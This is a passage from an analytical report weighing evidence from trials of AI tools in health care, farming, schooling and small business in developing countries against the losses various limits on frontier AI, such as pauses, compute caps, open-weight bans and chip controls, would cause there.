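Laboratory tests showed no clear benefit from the AI either. Its advice led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that did come back negative. It did not help them detect significantly more cases. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average, and these were about as likely to move the worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them. The workers adopted about a third of them and were only slightly better than chance at picking the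 ones that brought their decisions closer to the doctor's.

This weakens the evidence from Nairobi, where reviewers also judged diagnoses and treatment plans from the records. A language model can make a note fuller and more consistent, and a reviewer who never met the patient may mistake this for better care. The Kano result does not prove that this happened at Penda. The two tools had different instructions, and the health workers in Kano were often working outside their normal role. They said they would ordinarily have referred 77 per cent of these patients to a doctor. Still, the evidence for gains at Penda is strongest on the measures that matter least to patients.

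### Screening for disease

Prediction software has a narrower task in health care. In tuberculosis screening, for example, it scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease, and staff send people with high scores for a laboratory test. The software is most attractive where few people can read X-rays, and the shortage of radiologists is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

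The World Bank counts faster medical screening among the gains from AI that are already visible. But faster screening helps a patient only if the clinic then confirms the disease and treats it. A programme could screen 100,000 people and find many more cases than before, but save few patients because the drugs ran out. The Bank also uses tuberculosis screening to illustrate a trade-off between how cost-effective a programme is and how easily a government can expand it.

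The World Bank reports that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its impact on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It adds that few AI health tools have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. The Nairobi trial is therefore unusually informative, even though its main result was null.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry and its partners sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers by text message. Farmers who depend on rain have to guess when the monsoon will settle in. If they sow after an early shower and dry weather follows, the seedlings can die and the farmers have to buy seed again. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season.

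The University of Chicago team made the forecast by blending historical data, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines traditional physics-based simulation with machine learning (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*). The university led the comparison of candidate models for the ministry and brought in researchers from Indian institutes, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

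*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the team's method. Meteorologists usually score a forecasting model by its average accuracy across many measurements. A farmer deciding when to sow needs a more specific forecast, so the researchers tested how well each model predicted a measure of monsoon onset chosen for its use in farming. They checked the predictions against data that had not been used to build the models. The models could predict the onset for a region weeks in advance.

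The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon stopped advancing for several weeks. The forecast captured the pause, which was useful for anyone about to sow because the first rains had come. One good season is limited evidence, but anyone can check forecasts against the weather.

The figure of 38 million measures how many farmers the forecasts reached, not whether their incomes changed. To change a farmer's income, a forecast has to arrive in time, be believed and differ from what the farmer already expected, since a correct forecast of an ordinary monsoon changes no plans. The regional forecast must also be right for the farmer's village, and the farmer must be able to act on it, which may take cash or credit for different seed. The University of Chicago describes the forecasts as enabling farmers to adjust their planting, which is a statement about what they could do. Measuring the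 effect would require comparing sowing dates, spending and harvests between farmers who received the messages and similar farmers who did not.

A small effect on each person could still add up to a large total. If one farmer in ten changed a decision because of the forecast and each earned $10 more that season, the total gain would be $38 million. If nobody changed anything, the gain would be zero, even though the same number of messages had been sent.

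### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

Of the trials described here, the one in schooling had the most encouraging result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme at nine state schools in Benin City, the capital of Nigeria's Edo State. For six weeks in June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, could attend two 90-minute English sessions a week after school. They worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room keeping pupils on task.

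A lottery among pupils who had volunteered placed 657 in the programme and left 671 in ordinary lessons. At the end, pupils in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.37, based on the standard error. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The gain in the overall test score was larger, at 0.31 standard deviations, but that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the control group had less chance to learn. Pupils in the programme also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

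These are good results for an education programme. The median effect on test scores in trials from low- and middle-income countries was 0.10, according to a review that De Simone and colleagues cite. The gain came despite power cuts, internet failures and some control pupils attending the sessions.

One weakness is that about 36 per cent of pupils in the programme and half of those in the control group never took the final test. If the programme pupils who missed it were the weaker ones, the estimated effect would be too high. The researchers checked this by trimming the group with more test-takers until the two groups matched, and the effect stayed positive even on cautious assumptions.

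The result also depends heavily on one school. Idia College supplied a third of the programme's pupils, and without it the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. De Simone and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller sample, which makes the estimate less certain but does not by itself explain why it fell by nearly half.

Finally, pupils in the programme got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English and the control group got none, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time. De Simone and colleagues think extra time with a teacher explains little of the gain, because human tutoring in large groups usually has small effects. They suggest that a future trial include a group with teachers and no AI, which would separate the two effects.

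The programme cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would cost about $9. De Simone and colleagues equate the six-week gain in English with one and a half years of ordinary schooling. By their conversion, an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little pupils learn in a normal year as much as how much the chatbot taught them.

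They also calculate that benefits exceed costs by a factor of 161 to 260. The calculation uses wage data from Kenya and assumes that pupils keep the gain through 40 years of work, although nobody had retested them even a few months later. In their alternative estimate, the programme's value depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. It is worth 0.3 years of high-quality schooling if the gain lasts one year, and 0.9 years if it lasts for the three years that pupils have left in school.

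World Bank staff have since re-run the analysis and obtained the published numbers, according to the bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This rules out calculation errors, but it would take a new trial to show that the programme works elsewhere.

Other studies that De Simone and colleagues review show that results depend heavily on how pupils use the software. In Ghana, pupils who spent an hour a week with an AI maths tutor on a phone gained 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that a language model could improve pupils' maths but could harm their learning in the longer run if they relied on it too much. Prompts designed to protect learning gave better results. Pupils in the Edo sessions had such prompts and a teacher in the room, unlike a pupil who asks a chatbot for the answers at home.

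Software can also teach well without a language model. A study published in 2019 found that after-school lessons in India, using software that adapted to each pupil, raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations and Hindi scores by 0.23 over four and a half months. Those gains are similar in size to the ones in Edo.

### Business advice in Kenya

AI advice can also leave some people worse off. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. They gave one group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other a standard business guide. The trial ran from May to November 2023. The adviser cost a few dollars per person, while most business training costs hundreds.

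Over the following two months, the researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit (0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial lost nearly 10 per cent, while those above it gained about 15 per cent.

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. The confidence interval for the loss was entirely below zero (-0.15 to -0.03), but the interval for the gain included zero (-0.02 to 0.38). The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

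In the published version of their study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues report that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. They had first thought weaker owners did badly because they asked about harder problems, but dropped that explanation. According to their article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and a cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories.

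The participants were not typical of poor people in Kenya. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree, and all the participants had found the study online. Even so, the trial shows that cheap advice does not necessarily help those who have the least of it. In Edo, too, pupils from better-off homes and those with higher previous marks gained more, although the others still benefited.

### The AI behind each result

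The table below sorts these results by type of AI. "Older general model" means a large language model that newer ones have surpassed.

| Study | Tool and place | Kind of AI | Measured result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Advice to clinicians, Nairobi | Older general model | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors in records | Whether patients were healthier |
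| Agweyu and colleagues | Advice to clinicians, Nairobi and Kiambu, 2025 | Older general model (GPT-4o) | Better notes and plans; no significant change in treatment failure | Small effects, and any effect after 14 days |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Advice to health workers, Kano, 2025 | Older general model | Plans that looked better on paper; little or no improvement according to doctors on site | Any effect on patients' health |
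| World Bank | Medical screening, developing countries | Prediction software | Faster screening | Whether patients get treatment and recover |
| University of Chicago | Monsoon forecasts, India, 2025 | Prediction software | Accurate forecast of onset and pause; messages to 38 million farmers | Whether farmers harvested or earned more |
| De Simone and colleagues | English tutoring, Benin City, 2024 | Older general model (GPT-4) | Gain of 0.24 standard deviations in English | Whether pupils keep the gain, and whether other schools would see it |
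| Bastani and colleagues | Maths help, Türkiye | Older general model | Better learning with safeguards; harm when pupils used it as a crutch | Effects of regular use over a school year |
| Otis and colleagues | Business advice, Kenya, 2023 | Older general model (GPT-4) | No clear average effect; losses for weaker businesses | Whether either effect lasts beyond two months |

No result in the table comes from a current frontier model, and the World Bank likewise attributes most of AI's visible gains in public services to predictive algorithms. This is partly because trial results take time to publish. The Nairobi trial finished in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). Results published after a similar delay will be about a model that is about a year old. The absence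 of newer models from the table is therefore only weak evidence that they would add little.

Whether a better model would have produced larger gains depends on what limited the older ones. In Kano, the advice was often unhelpful, which a better model might fix. Giving the model the symptoms that the doctor had noted improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. In Nairobi, most of the advice behind the red alerts was sound, but officers frequently did not follow it. The Kenyan business owners received good suggestions as well as bad ones, and many chose the bad ones. In these last two cases, a more capable model would help only if it also changed how people used its advice, for instance by offering fewer generic suggestions.

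These gains are also unproven at larger scale. The Edo programme ran only in schools that already had computer labs, with trained teachers and monitors on hand, and De Simone and colleagues note that effects usually shrink as programmes grow. Penda's clinics were urban and private, with electronic records and regular audits of care. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good where care is worse. However, clinics with worse care are also less likely to have the computers and connections it needs. India's forecasts already reach far more people than any tutoring or clinical trial has, but there is no comparable measurement of their effect.

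The trials provide even less evidence about lasting outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for two weeks, De Simone and colleagues tested pupils at the end of the six-week programme, and Otis and colleagues surveyed business owners for two months. Longer use could bring larger gains as people learn which advice to trust. It could also weaken the skills of people who rely on AI. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk for clinicians, and the Turkish study found it among pupils.

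## Which limits on AI would take those gains away

None of the gains measured so far came from a current frontier model. Restraint would therefore leave the people who benefit worse off only if it restricted the tools they already use or delayed better ones that would have reached them later.

### The case that poor countries would lose little

The World Bank's economists believe developing countries can gain a great deal from AI without the biggest models. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Gill was urging governments to invest in AI and did not discuss slowing it. But if he is right, poor countries should lose little from a limit that affects only large models and big data centres.

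He means small AI, the Bank's name for low-cost tools that need little computing power, electricity or internet access. Some of these tools run entirely on a phone. Nuru, for example, works offline to diagnose crop disease from a photo of a leaf, and its diagnoses were more accurate than those of agricultural extension officers. Cough Against TB uses the sound of a cough to identify who needs a tuberculosis test. According to the World Bank, a model with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) fits on a phone or laptop, while one with more than 100 billion needs a data centre.

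Other tools are small only in what they require of the user. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read, but it relies on a large model running in the cloud. A cap on frontier models could hardly affect Nuru, but it could affect Ask Viamo Anything if the company that runs the large model had to withdraw it.

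Gill's claim also depends on what currently limits adoption. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. About nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Worldwide, about 2.2 billion people are still offline. A delay to better chatbots would not affect a school without electricity until it had power.

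AI tools can also fit local conditions poorly, and larger models would not necessarily fix that. In Thailand, a Google tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photos that nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. A model that Oxford researchers had trained on British hospital records to sort suspected Covid patients did much worse on patients in Viet Nam. Local data and better lighting would improve such tools more than another year of general progress in AI.

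All this supports the view that poor countries don't need to build frontier models themselves, though they may still gain when others build them.

### Where cheap models come from

Developers usually make small general-purpose models by adapting larger ones, and the World Bank observes that small models can do more as the frontier advances. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, could match that performance. Over the same two years, the price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text a model works with) at that level of performance fell from about $20 to $0.07.

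A long cap would eventually cut off this supply of better small models. On these figures, a frontier capability took about two years to reach a phone. If that pace held, developers could keep improving the AI on phones for roughly two years after a cap began by shrinking the last permitted frontier models. Further progress would then have to come from better methods or data. Two years is a rough estimate, because it comes from one level of capability and newer abilities may be harder to compress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better algorithms, which could stop the shrinking sooner.

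Large open-weight models should reach developing countries faster than phone-sized ones, because nobody has to shrink them first. But they need a server or a data centre, so their early users are mostly universities, companies and ministries.

The price figures, which end in late 2024, matter less for some uses than they seem to. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, even a free model would save only about 4 US cents per patient. Further price cuts would help more with tools that process far more text, such as one that listens to every consultation in full.

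Open weights are harder to replace. More than 60 institutions in 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America made by further training Meta's Llama 3. UlizaLlama, also adapted from Llama, answers questions in Swahili from pregnant women and new mothers. PROMPTS, the service that uses it, has enrolled more than 3 million people. Neither team had to pay to train a large model from scratch, and both could change the model in ways that a closed provider might not have allowed.

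Companies may restrict this supply even if no government requires it. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released notable models fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025. The number of open models can still grow while their share falls, so this doesn't prove that developing countries have fewer to choose from. But companies publish weights when they expect to earn more in related markets than they lose on the model itself, and those expectations can change. If most developers were going to stop publishing anyway, a ban on open weights would take away fewer benefits than today's reliance on them suggests.

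### Languages with little training data

Newer models might matter most to people whose languages today's models handle badly. According to the World Bank, large language models score about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French on tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge. The Bank also reports that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Dialects also reduce accuracy. In one study, replacing one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 per cent to about 65 per cent.

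If each new generation of models narrows these gaps, a Hausa speaker would lose more from a pause than an English speaker, who already has a model that works. The 45-point figure compares languages rather than generations of models, so it doesn't show whether the gaps are narrowing. Newer models might even widen them for a time. Models trained on text written by earlier models tend to drift towards the most common patterns, which could make them less useful to groups already underrepresented in the data.

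Much of the work on languages that AI handles poorly does not depend on frontier models. Malawi's National Language Data Trust signed 15 licensing agreements with partners such as media houses and government agencies, and increased the supply of good Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. Small models can also beat big ones on narrow tasks, as one did at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. A cap on frontier training would not stop a country from collecting audio from its radio archive or adapting a small model to it.

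Sometimes adapting an existing model isn't enough. A model that learned mainly from Latin-script languages tends to split other scripts into many more fragments, which loses some of the meaning, and fixing that may require a new base model. India's government has supported this approach by giving Sarvam AI, an Indian company, access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam launched two models trained entirely in India, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

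The draft treaty would restrict a project on that scale. Sarvam's chips amount to about 250 times what the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 4,000 chips each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about a week. So a threshold meant to stop superintelligence could also stop a developing country from training a large model in its own languages, unless negotiators made an exception.

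### A worked example of delay

How soon a pause would hurt a country depends on its diffusion lag, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and coming into routine use in that country. Suppose a country always uses what was available at the frontier L years earlier, and frontier development pauses for D years. The country loses nothing for the first L years, because everything due to reach it in that time already existed when the pause began. No new capabilities arrive for the next D years, and the country gradually falls D years behind the path it would otherwise have followed. It stays D years behind if frontier development resumes at its old speed.

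Its shortfall t years after the pause begins is zero until t reaches L, t − L while t is between L and L + D, and D after that.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The frontier stands at level 20 when a three-year pause begins, and it normally advances by one level a year. The country lags the frontier by six years, so it starts at level 14. In the last column, the pause leads companies and governments to work harder to spread existing tools, which cuts the lag to four years by year 4.

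| Years since the pause began | Country's level with no pause | With a three-year pause | With a pause and faster adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | 26 | 23 | 25 |

If the country's adoption lag stays the same, it loses nothing for six years, but from year 9 it is three levels behind where it would have been without a pause. If it adopts faster, it is two levels ahead of that no-pause path in year 4 and one level behind in the long run.

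That improvement counts in favour of the pause only if the pause caused it. If the lag would have fallen to four years anyway, the no-pause path improves as well. The country would still end up three levels behind that path, and would start to fall behind in year 4 instead of year 6. Countries that adopt AI quickly are better off overall, but a pause affects them sooner.

Real lags vary widely. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries got the steam engine about 80 years late, electricity 40 and the internet 20. AI has spread much faster, and middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Yet by April 2025 only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted it, according to the World Bank. Lags can also vary widely within a country. A programmer in Lagos may use a new model within days of its release, while a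 rural clinic in Nigeria may wait many years for any AI at all. A pause would affect the programmer almost immediately and the clinic much later.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be a very short pause in these terms. Successive waits could add up, since each model helps to build the next, but four waits of 90 days would delay the frontier by less than a year. For a country with a lag of six years, that is a small and distant loss. Testing before release delays a model that passes by only weeks. A cap that lasted decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might, would outlast almost any lag.

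### Limits that bite at once

The delay model assumes that older AI stays available while the most advanced AI stops improving. Some limits would restrict older AI too, and then a long lag would not protect a country.

Of the limits considered here, a ban on running models above a threshold that today's models already exceed would do the most to take away gains that researchers have measured. The tutoring sessions in Benin City and the clinical advice in Nairobi both ran on closed models, which stay on their provider's computers. If the provider had to switch those models off, both services would end the same day. Schools and clinics could keep some of the benefit by switching to smaller models below the threshold, but they would bear the cost of switching and the smaller models would be worse. The draft treaty avoids such a ban by letting people keep using existing copies of models. Its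 low threshold applies to training, so it would affect developers such as Sarvam immediately and users only later, as their tools aged.

A ban on publishing new open weights would leave existing copies in place, so the loss would begin with the next model that a local team would have adapted and grow with each later one. Organisations with money and a good connection could switch to closed models, but a clinic that needs AI to work offline or a ministry that must keep its data in the country could not. The World Bank worries most about outdated models in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where defenders have to keep pace with attackers.

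For the same reason, restricted release could hurt a bank more than a farm. When a company offers its newest model only to approved customers, everyone else loses access from the first day, but many would not have used it for years. Sorting benefit claims and flagging suspicious payments take a fraction of a frontier model's computing power. A security team facing attackers with better AI needs the newest model more urgently. Companies already impose such restrictions. Bloomberg reported in April 2026, in an article that the World Bank cites, that Anthropic had found its Mythos model too dangerous for release. If approved customers are mostly in rich countries, restricted release would become the gatekeeping Pakistan complained of, because a bank in Nairobi could be shut out even though it poses no more risk than one in London.

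### Chip controls and the US diffusion rule

Chip controls can also have an immediate effect, and the United States came close to imposing them on most of the world. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a three-tier worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced chips and certain AI models, according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions risk. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that these were selected closed models, whose weights the government wanted to control for national security reasons.

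Most proposals for restraint would limit what the leading states may build, but the diffusion rule would have limited what other countries could buy while American companies went on building. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, later said under Donald Trump that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau was defending its decision to drop the rule, so it had reason to stress the harm. Even so, the controls would have applied directly to other countries, whether or not they planned to build a dangerous model.

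Nvidia and other chipmakers opposed the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it, two days before companies had to comply. Because the main requirements never took effect, nobody can measure what poor countries would have lost under them.

The administration promised a replacement, but its later plans show no settled policy towards third countries. The government had still not formally rescinded the old rule when the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote about the January 2026 rules for China in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary. Press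 leaks summarised by Fudan University suggest that licensing would have depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted, with a separate tier for small purchases. A university buying a few chips might have had little trouble under that system, while a national data centre would have faced closer scrutiny.

US export rules for China have loosened somewhat. Since 15 January 2026 the US government has reviewed licence applications for certain advanced chips case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming it will refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Trump had said in December that he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

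Some American controls still affect third countries. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, it also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, as Nextgov reported. A developing country that could not get enough American chips might have turned to Huawei, but the guidance made that legally risky. Limits on American chips and the Huawei guidance together could leave a buyer with less choice than either would alone.

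How much a country loses without chips depends on what it would use them for. The World Bank says countries need data centres to build frontier AI, but not to adopt AI. A start-up can rent computing power by the hour from a foreign cloud provider, and a farmer who uses Nuru needs only a phone. The loss falls on those who want to train models in their own country or run open ones at scale without relying on a foreign company. Even that loss may be smaller than it looks, because a data centre can sit idle without skilled staff, local start-ups or affordable electricity.

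The next table compares the forms of restraint by the speed and size of the loss each would cause in developing countries. The sizes are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured them.

| Form of restraint | When the loss begins | Likely size in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | After the diffusion lag | Very small |
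| Testing before release | After the diffusion lag | Very small if models pass; similar to a cap if they fail |
| Long pause or cap that spares existing models | After the diffusion lag, so almost at once for the fastest adopters | Small at first, then up to the full length of the pause |
| Ban on training above a threshold that existing models exceed | At once for local developers; later for users | Large for countries that train their own models; growing for others |
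| Ban on running models above such a threshold | At once | Large, because it removes tools already in use |
| Ban on new open-weight releases | From the next release | Moderate and growing; largest for offline tools and neglected languages |
| Restricted release of the newest models | At once for those who would have used them | Small in health, farming and schooling; larger in cyberdefence |
| Chip controls on third countries | At once for new data centres | Large for countries building their own AI; small for users who keep access to foreign cloud services |

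## How the same delay compares between rich and poor countries

If restraint delayed AI by the same number of years everywhere, rich countries would lose far more money, because they already have more income and in most forecasts AI raises it by a larger percentage. People in poor countries could still lose more welfare. Income figures mostly leave out deaths and missed schooling, so these need to be counted separately.

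### What the forecasts say about who gains

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth are more useful for comparing countries than for estimating how much growth a limit on AI would take away. The forecasts compare an economy that has AI with one that doesn't, whereas most proposed limits would leave today's AI in use. The forecast totals also vary widely. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) cites two estimates of how much AI will raise American productivity over ten years, one of about 0.7 per cent and another with a median of 6.8 per cent, although both come from the same conceptual framework.

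The World Bank finds the smallest gap, estimating that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies markedly more productive, against 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. If those jobs gained equally everywhere, the two groups would lose similar shares of their output to a delay. But the estimate counts jobs that could benefit and does not measure how much they would gain or when. It also groups together countries as different as Brazil and Burundi.

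Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) find a wider gap. They added AI's productivity gains to the IMF's model of the world economy and simulated ten years, first assuming high gains and then low ones.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case | AI preparedness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | 0.77 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.73 |
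| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.68 |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.64 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.50 |
| Emerging markets in Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| Low-income group | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.35 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.35 |

The low-income group has only eight members, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal. Most other poor countries are in the last row, to which the model applies the low-income group's preparedness score.

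Suppose the gains in the high case built up evenly and restraint delayed all of them by two years. After ten years, the United States would be about 1.1 per cent poorer than without the delay, and the low-income group about 0.5 per cent poorer. The United States produces 25.1 per cent of world GDP in the model and the low-income group 1.5 per cent, so the American loss would be worth about 33 times as much in money. This calculation ignores the diffusion lag, which would postpone the poorer countries' loss.

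### Exposure, preparedness and access

In the IMF model, three things determine a country's productivity gain. Exposure is the share of its workers in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the availability of chips, data and AI technology. Cerutti and colleagues start from a benchmark country and scale its gain:

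country's gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

In sectors that trade little with other countries, such as building, schools and hospitals, exposure is 0.47 in the low-income group and 0.67 in the United States, a ratio of about 0.7. The ratio for preparedness is lower, at about 0.45. Multiplying the two gives 0.32, so with full access these sectors in the low-income group get about a third of the American productivity gain. Weak preparedness accounts for more of the shortfall than the mix of jobs does. The gap in GDP is narrower than the gap in productivity, probably in part because trade between countries in the model spreads some of the benefit of rich countries' growth to poorer ones.

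The American gain in GDP is twice the low-income group's in both the high and the low case, because the formula uses the same exposure and preparedness figures in each. The two-to-one ratio therefore follows largely from those inputs. New evidence about AI's overall power would not change it much, but evidence that AI helps people in occupations the index treats as unexposed would.

Access is the input that restraint could change directly. Cerutti and colleagues ran a scenario in which geopolitics and export restrictions halve the productivity gains from AI in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. The GDP gain in those countries falls by about one percentage point on average, while advanced economies and China are barely affected. The US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they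 would have used AI more. Such restrictions are the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned of. An equal delay for all countries, by contrast, takes more from those that would have gained more.

In the researchers' analysis, raising each poorer country's preparedness score to that of the best-prepared country in its group narrowed the gap with rich countries, but the gap remained large.

The World Bank's estimate of the gap is smaller mainly because it counts the jobs that could benefit from AI before accounting for whether the workers can get online. *Disruption without dividend?*, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. They found only a small gap between richer and poorer countries in the share of jobs that generative AI could assist, but the gap widened once they accounted for internet access, according to Human Resources Online. Dawn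 reports that workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could make more productive often lack a reliable connection.

Using surveys of workers' skills, Gmyrek and colleagues also found that people in developing countries do substantially less non-routine analysis, the kind of work generative AI is best at, even in occupations that the usual indices rate as highly exposed to AI. An accountant in a small firm in Dhaka may spend more of the day on routine entries than one in London, so rating both as equally exposed would overstate what AI could do for the accountant in Dhaka.

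### Two futures for sub-Saharan Africa

Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over a decade. This July estimate, also from IMF staff, is often the most hopeful number in discussions of AI in Africa. To reach it, adoption would have to rise from under 10 per cent now to levels seen in richer regions, AI would have to make farms more productive, and governments would have to improve power, internet connections and skills. Under current conditions, the estimated gain is 0.4 per cent.

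The method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the share of people and firms that adopt it and by the saving on each task. According to IMF figures, more than three-quarters of jobs in the region have little exposure to AI, compared with about 45 per cent in Europe. AI is likely to assist workers without replacing them in about 10 per cent of the region's jobs, compared with about 25 per cent in Europe and the Americas.

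In the IMF team's study, productivity in sub-Saharan Africa rises by only 0.2 per cent in ten years under current conditions, about a fifth of the gain in Europe. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (Inter Press Service, 2026), the team's own article about the study, calls this gain "little more than a rounding error", though it describes the figure as GDP. The study's GDP figure is higher because the researchers assume that firms would also invest more. Gains differ widely between countries in the region, and South Africa's productivity gain is about twice the regional average.

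In the high-adoption scenario, the productivity gain rises to 2.1 per cent. Faster adoption adds 0.8 percentage points, higher farm productivity another 0.8, and wider use in other sectors 0.3. The farm productivity adjustment corrects a weakness in the exposure index, which measures how much AI's abilities overlap with those a job requires. Farm work scores low because AI can't do physical tasks such as weeding a field. But a farmer who learns from AI when to sow or how to treat a pest may get a much larger harvest from the same work, and farming employs about half of the region's workers.

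That scenario could reverse the usual ranking. If adoption nearly doubled in Europe and the Americas, their productivity gain would rise only from about 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Wider use in farming and other sectors would also add to their gain, but much less than in Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa would then probably gain more from AI, as a share of income, than Europe, and lose more from an equal delay.

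A delay in frontier AI matters less to the region than whether those conditions are met. The difference between the two scenarios is 3.6 per cent of GDP, nine times the gain AI would bring under current conditions. About half the region's people lack reliable power. Routine outages affect 78 per cent of its firms and cost them an average of 8.4 per cent of annual sales. A country that fixed its electricity supply during a two-year pause could easily end up richer than one that had the newest AI throughout but still had power cuts.

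### One loss counted three ways

A person in a rich country who earns $80,000 a year might forgo 4 per cent of it because of restraint, while a person in a poor country who earns $2,000 might forgo 2 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but their two-to-one ratio matches the one Cerutti and colleagues find between the United States and the low-income group.

In money, the richer person loses $3,200 and the poorer one $40, a ratio of 80 to 1. As a share of income, the richer person loses twice as much. To compare how much the losses hurt, economists use a formula in which each extra dollar matters less the more a person already has:

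welfare cost ≈ x × c^(1 − η)

Here c is the person's income and x is the share of it they lose, written as a decimal. η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. When income rises by 1 per cent, an extra dollar is worth about η per cent less.

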